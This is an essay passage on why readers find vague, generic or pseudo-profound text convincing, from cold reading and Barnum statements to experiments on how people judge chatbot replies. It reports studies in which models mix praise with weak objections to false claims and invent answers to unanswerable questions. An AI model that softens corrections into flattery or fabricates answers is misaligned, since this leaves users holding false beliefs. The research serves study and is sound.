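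Their other suggestion seems more useful here. People often begin to reason carefully when they notice a conflict, such as a valid argument with a conclusion they find unbelievable. The sentence about accreditation could conflict with the board's register, or with something a colleague had said about the course. The line about the threshold doesn't conflict with anything the nurse knows, so nothing prompts her to look harder. She may also be short of time. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* notes that stress and time pressure, which are common when people look up health information online, can cut the checking stage short.

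### Cold reading

Fortune-tellers used these habits long before chatbots existed. In cold reading, a performer persuades a client she has never met that she knows all about his personality and problems. 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* quotes the psychologist Ray Hyman's 1977 article on how it works. The method assumes that people are more alike than different and that the same major transitions cause most of their problems. The performer sets the stage, perhaps with a crystal ball, and asks the client to cooperate. She speaks with confidence, draws on stock phrases, flatters, and gives the impression of knowing more than she says. She also "fishes" by getting the client to talk about himself. Hyman wrote that "the client will do the rest" if she makes a plausible case that the reading ought to fit.

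Some stock phrases have almost no content by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, which assigns zero bits to a logical truth. For example, a script that the psychologist Bertram Forer adapted for his students in 1948 describes a person as sociable at times and reserved at others, which is close to a logical truth.

Fishing, by contrast, lets a reader sound specific without taking a risk. If a client mentions early on that his father died in the spring, the reader can speak half an hour later of an older man the client has lost. The detail is specific and correct, but a reader with insight and a reader without it who had listened would each have a 90% chance of producing it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a client who began 10% confident that the reader had insight should still be 10% confident.

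Hyman attributed this to the ordinary process of comprehension, not to stupidity. People understand what they hear by bringing context and expectations to it, and the same process can lead them to find a message where there is none. He thought it might fool the fortune-teller too. A cold reading can therefore work without anyone intending to deceive, which makes it a natural comparison for a chatbot.

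The best-known version of that comparison is a July 2023 essay by the web developer and writer Baldur Bjarnason, which he summarizes in *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*. He argues that every chatbot reply is just a statistically plausible guess, and that users' minds make it look coherent. In his view, this is why so many people believe chatbots are intelligent when they are not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called the essay a fantastic analysis. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post, objects to how Bjarnason argues, saying that the title primes readers to be sceptical and that some of the statements seem tailored to close off other lines of enquiry.

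The essay also confuses two meanings of "plausible". A fortune-teller's phrase is plausible because it is true of nearly everyone. "Paris" is plausible after "The capital of France is" because it is an extremely probable continuation, but the resulting claim is highly specific, since it rules out every other city. A model can produce sentences that are predictable as text but specific enough to be wrong, and many of them are correct. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested answered most clearly worded factual questions correctly, which they could not have done with stock phrases that suit everybody. When a model gives a wrong drug dose, a reader cannot make it right by finding a way in which it applies to her, as she could with a fortune-teller's phrase.

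So the comparison fails as a general explanation of why people think chatbots are capable. A run of specific, correct answers is good evidence that a system can answer questions of that kind, for the same reason that vague statements that turn out to be right are almost no evidence of ability.

The comparison works better for conversations like the nurse's. Suppose she then writes that her father was also a nurse and that he died in the spring, and the chatbot replies, "You are still finishing his shift." She might feel that it had understood something she hadn't said. But her message had already mentioned her father, his job and his death. The chatbot added a link between them, which could be worth considering, as it would be if a friend had suggested it. The reply shows that the system can use what she typed, but it isn't evidence that the system detected anything she hadn't told it.

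A reader who knows she is using a language model may still believe what it tells her. 18Forty describes research by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn in which performers gave fake psychic demonstrations. Many participants believed the powers were genuine even though the experimenters had told them they were watching a magician. Those experiments involved human performers, but they give some reason to doubt that telling users "this is only a language model" would by itself do much to prevent false beliefs.

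### When a vague answer is the honest one

A caterer who has only seen the invitations should say "between 100 and 200", because her evidence supports nothing narrower. The chatbot could have told the nurse, "Some people are glad they left and some regret it, and I can't tell from one question which you would be." That reply has very little content, and hardly anything she could discover would refute it, but nobody would think it showed insight into her. The line about the threshold has about as little content, and its fault is that it suggests much more insight than that content supports.

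Someone might object that counting bits misses the purpose of such lines. Bar-Hillel and Carnap allowed that a logical truth, which has zero bits in their sense, could carry much "psychological information" for a particular person. A proof can teach a mathematician something even though its conclusion rules nothing out. Popper also granted that untestable theories can be enlightening. The line about the threshold might remind the nurse of something she already knew and had been avoiding.

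That is possible, and she can check by trying to say what the line brought to mind. It might be, for instance, that she has wanted to leave ever since two wards merged. That thought is specific enough for her to ask whether it is true and whether it is a reason to resign. The chatbot deserves some credit for prompting it, but the knowledge was hers. If she can't say what she has learned, she has only the feeling of depth to go on.

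Simply making every reply more definite would not help either. Software can push a model towards specific wording, but a model with no information about the course would then produce more sentences like the one about accreditation.

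## Experiments on how people rate meaningless and generic statements

If readers supply much of the meaning of a vague sentence, they should find some depth even in randomly generated sentences. Pennycook and colleagues tested this with sentences from two websites. One picks words at random from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a doctor and best-selling spiritual author, and arranges them grammatically. The other, created by Seb Pearce, does the same with a list of profound-sounding words he compiled. Typical results are "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". Psychologists call such sentences pseudo-profound because they seem to have a deep meaning, although none was intended.

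The researchers did not tell participants how the statements were produced, only that they came from "relevant websites". They asked participants to think about what each statement might mean and then rate how profound it was, from 1 ("not at all profound") through "somewhat", "fairly" and "definitely" to 5 ("very profound"). Every rating above 1 means the participant found the statement at least somewhat profound, so a 3 is mildly positive.

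### Random sentences, tweets and quotations

In Study 1, 279 students at the University of Waterloo gave ten random sentences an average rating of 2.6. The average was above 3 for 27.2% of the students and below 2 for only 18.3%. Over a third of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, but excluding those students made little difference to the results.

Because few people talk in randomly generated sentences, Pennycook and colleagues added ten of Chopra's tweets, such as "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness", to twenty random sentences in Study 2. The 187 American adults in the analysis rated the tweets 2.77 on average and the random sentences 2.46. Their ratings of the two kinds correlated at 0.88, where 1 would mean that a person's rating of one perfectly predicted their rating of the other. The researchers had chosen tweets for their vagueness,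 and they warn against applying the result to Chopra's work as a whole.

A correlation between ratings of real and generated statements doesn't show that readers can't tell them apart. If everyone had rated Chopra's tweets exactly one point higher than the generated statements, the correlation would have been perfect. Brogden (2020), in *Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source*, an undergraduate thesis that Pennycook supervised at the University of Regina, added lines by the psychologist Jordan Peterson and by a generator that imitates him. The 163 participants rated the real lines higher than the generated ones, 2.84 against 2.56 for Chopra and 2.67 against 2.26 for Peterson. Brogden nevertheless calls the real and generated lines "psychologically indistinguishable", based on correlations above 0.70.

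In Study 3, 114 participants rated random sentences and Chopra tweets alongside sentences with a clear meaning, which were either motivational quotations ("A wet person does not fear the rain") or mundane statements ("Newborn babies require constant attention"). The quotations averaged 3.05, the random sentences and tweets together 2.72, and the mundane statements 1.44. In Study 4 the researchers dropped the tweets and the mundane statements. The 232 participants gave the quotations an average of 3.13 and the random sentences 2.29, a wider gap than in Study 3.

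Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding meaning in the clouds*, found almost the same gap in two further samples of about 200 people, with averages of 3.13 against 2.31 and 3.22 against 2.33. On average, readers rated sentences that somebody meant as more profound than random ones, but by less than one point on a scale that spans four. They still rated the average random sentence slightly above "somewhat profound".

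### Generosity and discrimination

Suppose Anna and Ben both give random, pseudo-profound sentences an average rating of 3. Anna gives the quotations 4.5, so she can tell the two kinds apart, though she readily calls sentences profound. Psychologists call that readiness a response bias. Ben gives the quotations 3 as well, and psychologists say he lacks sensitivity because he sees no difference between the two kinds. Pennycook and colleagues measured sensitivity by subtracting each person's average for the pseudo-profound sentences from their average for the quotations, which gives Anna 1.5 and Ben 0.

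Nearly half the participants in Study 3 gave every mundane statement a 1, but 22 of the 114 gave them unusually high ratings and also rated the pseudo-profound items higher than the other participants did. In Study 4, people who gave high ratings to random sentences tended to give them to quotations too, with a correlation of 0.43. People who like such sentences also tend to hold paranormal beliefs, and a researcher quoted by ZME Science thinks failure to discriminate explains this more than general credulity does.

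People who think more analytically did only slightly better. The researchers measured analytic thinking with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In an example from Brogden, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 40 days. Many people say it covered half the loaf after 20 days, but the answer is 39. In Study 1, students who did well on such questions rated random sentences lower, with a correlation of −0.33. In Study 3, the correlation with sensitivity was only 0.23, so differences in analytic thinking accounted for about 5% of the differences in sensitivity. In Study 4, that correlation was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance, though it was 0.19 among people who did not know of Chopra. Walker and colleagues found a significant correlation of about the same size as Study 3's in their first experiment, but no significant correlation in their second.

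Walker and colleagues also tested whether people see patterns that aren't there. They showed participants runs of random coin tosses, such as HTHHTTTTHH, and asked how random or predetermined each looked. People who saw more design in the tosses gave higher ratings to random sentences (a correlation of 0.35) and to quotations (0.17). This fits the idea that readers find meaning in whatever they are given, although a correlation cannot show that one habit causes the other.

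The quotations use plain words, while the random sentences are full of words like "consciousness" and "infinite". Readers who dislike New Age vocabulary will therefore get a high sensitivity score even if they haven't noticed that the random sentences are empty. In Study 2, people who knew who Chopra was rated the random sentences at 2.3, against 2.6 for everyone else, perhaps because they recognized the style. Pennycook and colleagues accept that the two sets of sentences should match more closely. This weakness in the score matters for chatbots because they can write empty statements in plain words. The nurse's chatbot wrote "What leaves you now was never yours", which is worded like a motivational quotation, so a dislike of jargon would not have made her suspicious.

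### Whether the random sentences were empty

In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Dalton (2016) objects that the researchers had decided in advance that the sentences were worthless. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and asked who had said it, and she kept thinking about it after Dalton told her that a computer had. In Buddhism, "phenomena" includes the passing thoughts and emotions that distract people, so the sentence can mean that contemplating wholeness calms those thoughts and emotions. Dalton argues that it makes no difference whether a sage or a computer prompts an insight, and that the right test is to contemplate a line for minutes or even months and see what happens. A line about a "high-frequency blossoming of interconnectedness" failed this test for Dalton.

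Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit* that they define bullshit by how someone produces it, so a statement is still bullshit even if a reader finds meaning in it. They had expected people to find meaning, since that was what they set out to measure. They also tested whether reflective people were less inclined to mark down the sentences that are easiest to interpret, as Dalton's view might imply if high ratings reflected real insight. They compared the five random sentences from Study 2 with the highest ratings, including "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" (2.87), with the five with the lowest, including "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" (2.16). People who were better at reasoning problems gave lower ratings to both sets, and the correlation was stronger for the highest-rated sentences (−0.36) than for the lowest-rated ones (−0.23).

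The definition only determines what to call the sentences. Both sides agree that a sentence can be bullshit because of how it was produced and still prompt a useful thought. The reanalysis is better evidence, because it makes it unlikely that unusually thoughtful readers gave most of the high ratings. But it doesn't rule out readers like Dalton's friend, who found a meaning for "phenomena" through ten years of Buddhist practice, which is different from skill at reasoning problems. A program that shuffles a spiritual writer's vocabulary will also sometimes put together words that already belong together in a tradition.

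None of the four studies asked participants to write down what a sentence meant to them. Dalton's friend could have given a sentence a 4 and explained why, while another participant could have given it a 4 because it sounded wise. Both ratings would count the same in the average, although only the friend would have a thought to examine further.

### What a rating leaves out

Participants read in the instructions that the research was about "how people experience the profound", which gave them a reason to look for profundity. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people may also assume the statements in a psychology experiment are supposed to mean something. The nurse had no such instructions, but she had asked a question and would naturally read the reply as an answer, so she may have been just as ready to find meaning in it.

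These experiments also asked for ratings and did not measure whether people formed false beliefs. Someone who gives "The future explains irrational facts" a 4 may not have concluded anything about the future, and risks nothing by rating it generously. The deception that would matter to the nurse is a false belief about herself or the chatbot. In PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, the researcher Petrocelli notes that almost nobody had tested whether bullshit damages people's beliefs more than lies do.

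There is even less evidence about how people act. ZME Science mentions a Swedish study in which people who found more meaning in pseudo-profound statements were less likely to do things such as donate to charity. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reading the statements made anybody less generous.

Presentation may also matter. *Situational Factors Influencing Receptivity to Bullshit* describes three experiments that varied reading conditions, including how easy the sentences were to process. According to Brogden's summary, people find pseudo-profound sentences less profound when the presentation makes them harder to read. Chatbot prose is rarely hard to read in that way.

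### A famous name helps most when the sentence is empty

The nurse's reply came from a system she had reason to trust, not from an anonymous list, so the effect of a source's reputation matters. *Who said it?* (2020) reports two experiments in which people rated pseudo-profound sentences and meaningful quotations on their own, with a famous author's name attached, or inside a short story. Each person saw all three contexts in the first experiment and only one in the second. A famous name raised the ratings of the pseudo-profound sentences, but its effect on the meaningful quotations was inconsistent.

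That makes sense if readers turn to the source when the sentence itself gives them little to judge. Acerbi and Tehrani's *Did Einstein really say that?* reports a compatible result with real quotations. They showed people pairs of little-known quotations on the same topic, credited one at random to a famous man and the other to an invented name, and asked which was more inspirational. The famous name made no significant difference for quotations about love and friendship, money and success, or science and literature. How often people had chosen a quotation in an earlier round without names did predict how often they chose it in this one.

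This null result is uncertain because some participants may have answered at random. As a check, every participant chose between a real quotation and "The it then said it to the boring good morning". The researchers excluded the 39 of 200 people who chose the nonsense. If those 39 were clicking at random, about as many others would have picked the real quotation by luck and stayed in the analysis, which would make a small effect of fame harder to detect. The same problem may affect other studies of paid online volunteers, including several on profundity. Some of the 3s and 4s for random sentences may come from people who hardly read them.

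Brogden's second study tested the effect of trust more directly. All 317 participants had heard of Chopra, Peterson or both, and about half of them saw who had written each line. Seeing Chopra's name did not change the ratings, while seeing Peterson's lowered them slightly among both fans and non-fans, which Brogden suspects was due to chance. Fans gave higher ratings than non-fans whether or not they saw a name.

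The design was weak, as Brogden acknowledges, so this is at most weak evidence against an effect of trust. A screening question had asked about both men at the start, so people in the group without names could guess who had written what. People who say they are fans may also partly be people who rate everything kindly. In the group without names, being a fan of Peterson predicted high ratings for Chopra's lines about as well as being a fan of Chopra did (correlations of 0.67 and 0.65).

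The largest study measured how credible people found statements, not how profound. PsyPost reports that about 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same pseudo-profound statements more credible when researchers attributed them to a scientific authority than to a spiritual guru. *The effect of source credibility on the evaluation of statements* (2022) used ambiguous recordings about the cosmos and also found that listeners considered a scientist more credible than a guru. The 2022 paper was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results, so they could not have chosen their hypothesis to suit the data.

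These experiments suggest that the kind of source matters more than its fame. A scientist's name can make a meaningless statement more believable even though no scientific finding supports it. A trusted chatbot may have a similar advantage, but this is a guess because the experiments varied only human sources.

### Scrambled physics

In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) tested whether the taste for pseudo-profound sentences is limited to spiritual language. They replaced the central words in real laws of physics with random entries from a physics glossary. One of the resulting statements refers to "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how truthful each statement was, from 1 to 5, and how profound they found the usual pseudo-profound sentences.

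Evans and colleagues found that, across 1,948 Americans, ratings of the spiritual sentences and ratings of the fake physics correlated at 0.60. They had expected the two to be unrelated or even opposed, citing earlier research in which people's judgments in one area of life poorly predicted their judgments in another. Willingness to take financial risks, for example, is only weakly related to willingness to take risks with health. They also cite a study by Čavojová and colleagues that found a link of about the same strength between ratings of pseudo-profound sentences and ratings of empty statements about health, relationships, economics and politics. A habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire says explains little of this. Evans and colleagues measured that habit in one of their studies, and it correlated at only 0.18 with ratings of the spiritual sentences and 0.16 with ratings of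 the fake physics.

Readers barely distinguished the real laws from the scrambled ones, rating them 3.01 and 2.75 for truthfulness on average. The researchers admit that the real laws may have been too difficult for laypeople to judge, and a 3 on such a scale may just mean "I can't tell". People who scored higher on a short quiz of basic science did not give the fake laws noticeably lower ratings, but the quiz had items as easy as whether the centre of the Earth is hot, so its scores may not have identified anyone who knew much physics.

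A physicist could have seen at once that the fakes were nonsense, because the sentence violates the definitions of "sublimation" and "photon". No expert could do the same for Dalton's example, because "wholeness" and "infinite" have no comparable definitions. Laypeople are in much the same position with both kinds of sentence, except that they could ask a physicist about the fake physics.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

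The nurse's reply, unlike all these sentences, is about her. Psychologists have studied statements about the reader for much longer, beginning with an experiment Bertram Forer published in 1949. According to Colby College, Forer gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later he gave each student a personal sketch, supposedly based on the results, of 13 statements such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you."

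Forer gave every student the same sketch, using statements he had taken from a newsstand astrology book. According to Shortcogs, the students rated the assessment 4.26 on average on a scale from 0 to 5. Pennycook and colleagues recount that even the most sceptical student accepted 8 of the 13 statements, and that all the students judged the test a good or perfect instrument for measuring personality. Statements that fit almost everyone but seem personal are now called Barnum statements, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

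Unlike participants in the studies of profundity, Forer's students formed a false belief. Many of the 13 statements were probably true of most of them, but they wrongly concluded that the test could reveal an individual's personality. Forer called this the fallacy of personal validation, meaning that test-takers' satisfaction is no evidence that a test works.

The original sample was small and unusual, with thirty-nine students in their own teacher's classroom, but later studies replicated the result. A set of lecture slides, *The Barnum Effect*, gives an average rating of 4.2 across replications from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Shortcogs, people rate a description as more relevant when they believe someone prepared it for them personally. Teachers still use the effect in class. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* describes materials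 for producing it in students, so that they learn first-hand why a test that seems accurate to them isn't thereby shown to be valid.

High ratings for a generic sketch would be less troubling if people rated an accurate description clearly higher. *A new way of looking at the Barnum effect* (Poškus, 2014) compared ratings of accurate and inaccurate descriptions among Lithuanian university students. The students filled in a standard 240-item personality questionnaire, and two or three weeks later 243 of them came back for a profile with their name on it. Some profiles followed the student's real scores, and some reversed them. Others ignored the scores and either described the student as average on all five traits or flattered the student.

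The accurate, generic and flattering profiles each got a typical rating of 6 out of 7, with no significant differences among them. The reversed profiles got a 5. The gap between reversed and accurate profiles was a little wider than the gap between reversed and generic ones. This is weak evidence of a slight advantage for accuracy, but groups of about 60 people are too small to establish it.

The accurate and generic profiles also overlapped. Poškus assembled the accurate ones from stock sentences, and a student with a middling score on a trait received the same sentence as everyone in the generic group. On a questionnaire scored this way, about 38% of people should fall in the middle band for any one trait, so many of the "accurate" profiles were partly generic. A description with more individual detail might have done better.

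Poškus argues that accepting such feedback is partly rational, because generic statements are often true of the reader. The students' ratings of single sentences support this. Among those who received the flattering profile, more conscientious students rated the sentence calling them conscientious as more accurate (a correlation of 0.57). People can evidently check a definite claim about themselves against what they know, but they were much worse at noticing that a whole profile contained nothing particular to them.

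The reversed profiles come closest in these experiments to testing whether people will accept a false description. Poškus designed them to be wrong about the students, but they were not always badly wrong, because a sentence about either extreme of a trait only moderately misdescribes a student near the average. Still, at least half the students in that group gave their profile 5 or more out of 7.

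## Experiments on how people judge text from AI systems

Forer's students believed that a personality test had revealed their character. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with predictions credited to AI. They recruited 300 adults online and analysed the answers of the 238 who finished and passed attention checks. Each participant gave a date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test adapted from the Myers-Briggs, and invested $10,000 of play money over ten rounds of a market game. Participants were told they would then receive three personal predictions about their investing, one from astrology, one from the personality test and one from AI. The researchers had actually written the predictions beforehand, using ChatGPT to vary the wording, and randomly assigned each participant either favourable or unfavourable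 ones.

The positive predictions described the participant as a rational investor with a good grasp of their emotions who would earn above-average returns in the long run. The negative ones described an impulsive investor who would earn below-average returns. In the researchers' examples, the three versions share these descriptions and differ mainly in their openings. The astrological version starts with the Moon approaching Saturn, and the AI version includes the line "AI sifts through the noise to forecast your next move".

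### Believing a prediction because of its source

Participants rated each made-up prediction from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The prediction is accurate" and "The prediction describes me very well". They rated the astrological version 0.66 points less valid than the AI version, but rated the AI and personality-test versions about equally valid, with no significant difference between them.

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that people generally found the predictions convincing holds only for the half who got good news. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis that reanalyses the same participants, reports average validity ratings across the three sources of 4.89 for good news and 3.70 for bad. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who got bad news leaned slightly towards disbelief. The gap was wider when people rated how personal their prediction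 seemed (5.18 against 3.70), although none of the predictions were personal. A nurse who already half wants to resign may judge a vague reply that calls her wish "a threshold" just as favourably.

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI prediction. With other traits held constant, each extra point of belief in the first was associated with 0.31 extra points of belief in the second. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", meaning that people trust AI through intuition and mental shortcuts, much as others trust horoscopes. A simpler explanation is that the predictions shared sentences. A cautious investor who reads three times that she invests cautiously will agree each time, whether or not she believes in astrology.

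Their separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs is better evidence, because its score doesn't depend on those sentences. Scores ran from 15 to 95, and participants who scored 50 points higher rated the AI prediction about one point more valid. But the questionnaire counts belief in God, heaven and the soul alongside belief in horoscopes and unlucky numbers, so it partly measures how religious someone is. Analytic thinking made no significant difference to how valid people found the AI prediction, and the estimate leaned towards more analytic people finding it more valid.

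These participants had good reason to believe that a system had analysed their play, because the researchers had told them it would and they had just played ten rounds. The researchers deliberately created this false belief about the source, so the experiment cannot show that the text alone would have done so. The experiment also ended with the ratings. Lee's thesis proposes a further study of whether such predictions change people's later behaviour in ways that make the predictions more likely to come true.

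Later experiments have used models that really did adapt their replies. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who repeatedly asked a model for relationship advice, which is close to the nurse's situation. The model personalized its replies using memory for some participants, using a survey for others, and not at all for the rest. Participants rated the two personalized versions as more personal than the plain one by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, which are fairly large gaps. So readers have some ability to tell whether a reply draws on facts about them, at least after several conversations. Many changes in how participants saw the model and sought advice appeared in all three groups. The researchers suggest that repeated use itself may matter, though answering the same questions repeatedly could also change people's answers.

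Personalization can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated how true various statements were, and some then received personalized replies from a bot. Their ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.1 in the control group. They were also more likely to say they felt better informed, and on average they were, so that feeling is not in itself a sign of deception.

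### Vague corrections of false statements

A model can also mislead by objecting too gently to a mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on vague replies and accuracy. The researchers turned wrong options from multiple-choice exam questions into false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years, when the real cycle is about eleven. They presented these statements to seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Sometimes they asked directly whether a statement was true, and sometimes they included it in a request from a student who wanted search terms for an exam or a professor who wanted papers to read.

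The models objected to the statement in 65.3% of their replies to the student and the professor. Of all these replies, 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or confirmation (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). When models objected, typically fewer than half the replies stated outright that the claim was wrong. The others used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which two or three contained the objection. Most of the models objected more often when the researchers just asked whether the statement was true, so missing knowledge does not explain all of these failures.

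A reply may be full of specific facts and still be vague about what the reader most needs to know. For example, calling a claim "an oversimplification" rules out very little, because the claim could be nearly right or completely wrong.

To see what readers made of this, the researchers recruited 300 paid volunteers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese, and assigned them at random to one of four kinds of reply:

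- explicit refutation, with no praise or confirmation
- an indirect objection, with no praise or confirmation
- praise or confirmation followed by an indirect objection
- praise or confirmation only.

Each participant saw five false statements, each with a model's reply of the assigned kind, and rated how accurate each statement was before and after reading the reply. The researchers hid the study's purpose by asking participants for the three best search terms in each reply. This also made participants read much as a student would when trying to complete another task.

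Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation, in which a model wrote plainly that a statement was wrong, reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. After an indirect objection, English speakers labelled the false statement inaccurate in 28.7% of ratings and German speakers in 28.6%. Explicit refutation raised these shares to 46.7% and 43.8%, still less than half.

By contrast, the Chinese speakers' beliefs changed significantly only after replies that praised or confirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. The Chinese speakers were more educated on average, and readers of Chinese may be more used to indirect criticism, but the result could also be due to chance, since each group had about 25 people. Still, the result is reason enough not to conclude that indirect corrections fail everywhere.

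Even among English and German speakers, directness may not be the only reason explicit refutation worked better than an indirect objection. The explicit replies contained several refutations, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of objection, so some readers may have missed the shorter correction. The researchers also chose hard statements that at least one model had failed to challenge even when asked directly. Every statement was false, so a reader who came away from the replies suspicious of everything would have looked well informed. Adding some true statements would show whether readers had learned which claims were wrong or had only become warier.

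These readers saw the false claim in the request, and the vague reply did not correct it. Definitions that require a speaker to cause a false belief would not count this as deception. Wu and colleagues' definition also covers maintaining a false belief, although it requires intent. For the nurse, the result could be the same either way. If she had written, "The course is accredited, so should I go?" and the chatbot had answered with forty lines on careers in wellness, including a remark that accreditation in this field "can be nuanced", she could easily have read that as a yes.

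The researchers found a simple partial remedy, which was to make the models' replies begin with the words "Wait a minute". The models then objected more often to false statements, but also to true ones. In English, a few models objected to false statements as often as they did when asked directly. The researchers did not show these replies to readers.

### What readers infer from the wording

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 US participants exam and trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible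 answers.

One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal scores gave 75 to 78%, but the estimates of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations gave only 59 to 60%. The models contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

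On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate the models' accuracy here without being especially gullible. But the choice of questions cannot explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

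A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". But the long explanations did not help them judge the answers. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that chance could easily produce.

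Readers were less confident in an answer when it came with "I am not sure" and more confident when it came with "I am sure." When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers estimated the chance that an answer was correct more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But readers of the exam questions did not answer more of them correctly. Most knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. A "not sure" beside the accreditation would have helped the nurse more, because it would have given her a reason to check the register.

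The researchers instructed the models to write these hedges. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. So a hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's real chance of error.

People may also dislike it when a model admits it can't answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 replies each. Some replies were correct, some were false, and for most participants some were refusals. The researchers instructed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the false answers. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the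 false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Training a model on those satisfaction scores would therefore teach it to make up answers rather than refuse.

A refusal here was a single flat sentence. Adding a reason made people more satisfied as long as refusals were rare, but refusing did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a chatbot with a persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no way of answering, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

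Their experiment included no vague replies. If readers mark refusals down heavily and falsehoods they recognize somewhat, a vague reply like the one about the threshold could be rated above both, because it feels like an answer and contains nothing they can mark as wrong. This is a guess, but adding vague replies as a fourth category in the same experiment could test it.

### Persuasion by many facts

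Persuasive text is not always vague. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models argued about politics with participants. The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions, counted the factual claims they made, and compared the average number of claims under each instruction with participants' attitudes after the conversation. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. The researchers also scored the claims for accuracy and found that the settings that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate.

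This result does not show that vague text misleads people, because the persuasive replies were specific. Each added claim could be wrong, and a fact-checker with the transcript could find the false ones. Readers miss them because they don't have time to look up two dozen claims during a conversation. More time and better sources would not help a reader refute the line about the threshold.

The two routes therefore need different remedies. Software that checks claims could help with the political arguments, but not with text that makes no checkable claims. The researchers could score each political conversation for accuracy only because it contained checkable claims.

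It is also uncertain whether the facts themselves persuaded people. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction that draws out more facts may also make a reply longer or more assured in tone. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises confidence in an answer. A large number of statistics may persuade some readers partly by making the reply seem knowledgeable. If so, the two routes are more alike than their content suggests.

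### Liking a text and recognizing its author

Several experiments asked readers about taste or authorship instead of truth. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) quote the philosopher Roger Scruton's view that kitsch deceives people into thinking they feel "something deep and serious". They took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. They then asked readers which of the two was kitschier, without telling them where either came from.

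Readers' answers depended on what they meant by "kitsch". Those who took the word to mean sentimentality or stock emotions picked the model's story 85.1% of the time, while those who took it to mean bad art did so only 31.8% of the time. Readers generally enjoyed the model's stories more. The sample was small, with ten pairs of stories from one 2024 model, and a story makes no claim that could deceive anyone about the world. Still, many readers could detect a ready-made emotional appeal when asked about it in the right terms, and asking whether they enjoyed the stories would not have shown this. Someone who liked the chatbot's reply might also notice how stock it was if prompted to look.

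Older research tested whether people could tell machine text from human text. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that participants correctly identified the source of self-descriptions, such as those for dating and professional profiles, only 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing at random would get 50%. Some participants took a warm tone as a sign of a human writer.

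In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, participants had to pick Dennett's answer from a set that also contained four of the model's, which the researchers had not selected for quality. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did hardly better than chance.

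In 2023 it was news that a model could fool experts half the time, but GPT-3 is now several generations old, and few people would be surprised if a current model did better. The experiment's relevance here was always limited, because an expert who picks out Dennett's answer has recognized his style and opinions but has not shown that the answer is true. Dennett could have been wrong about free will while one of the model's answers was right. The model had also learned from a writer who argued for definite positions, so its imitations may have contained real arguments, unlike the random sentences in Pennycook's experiments.

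### Belief and action after a vague reply

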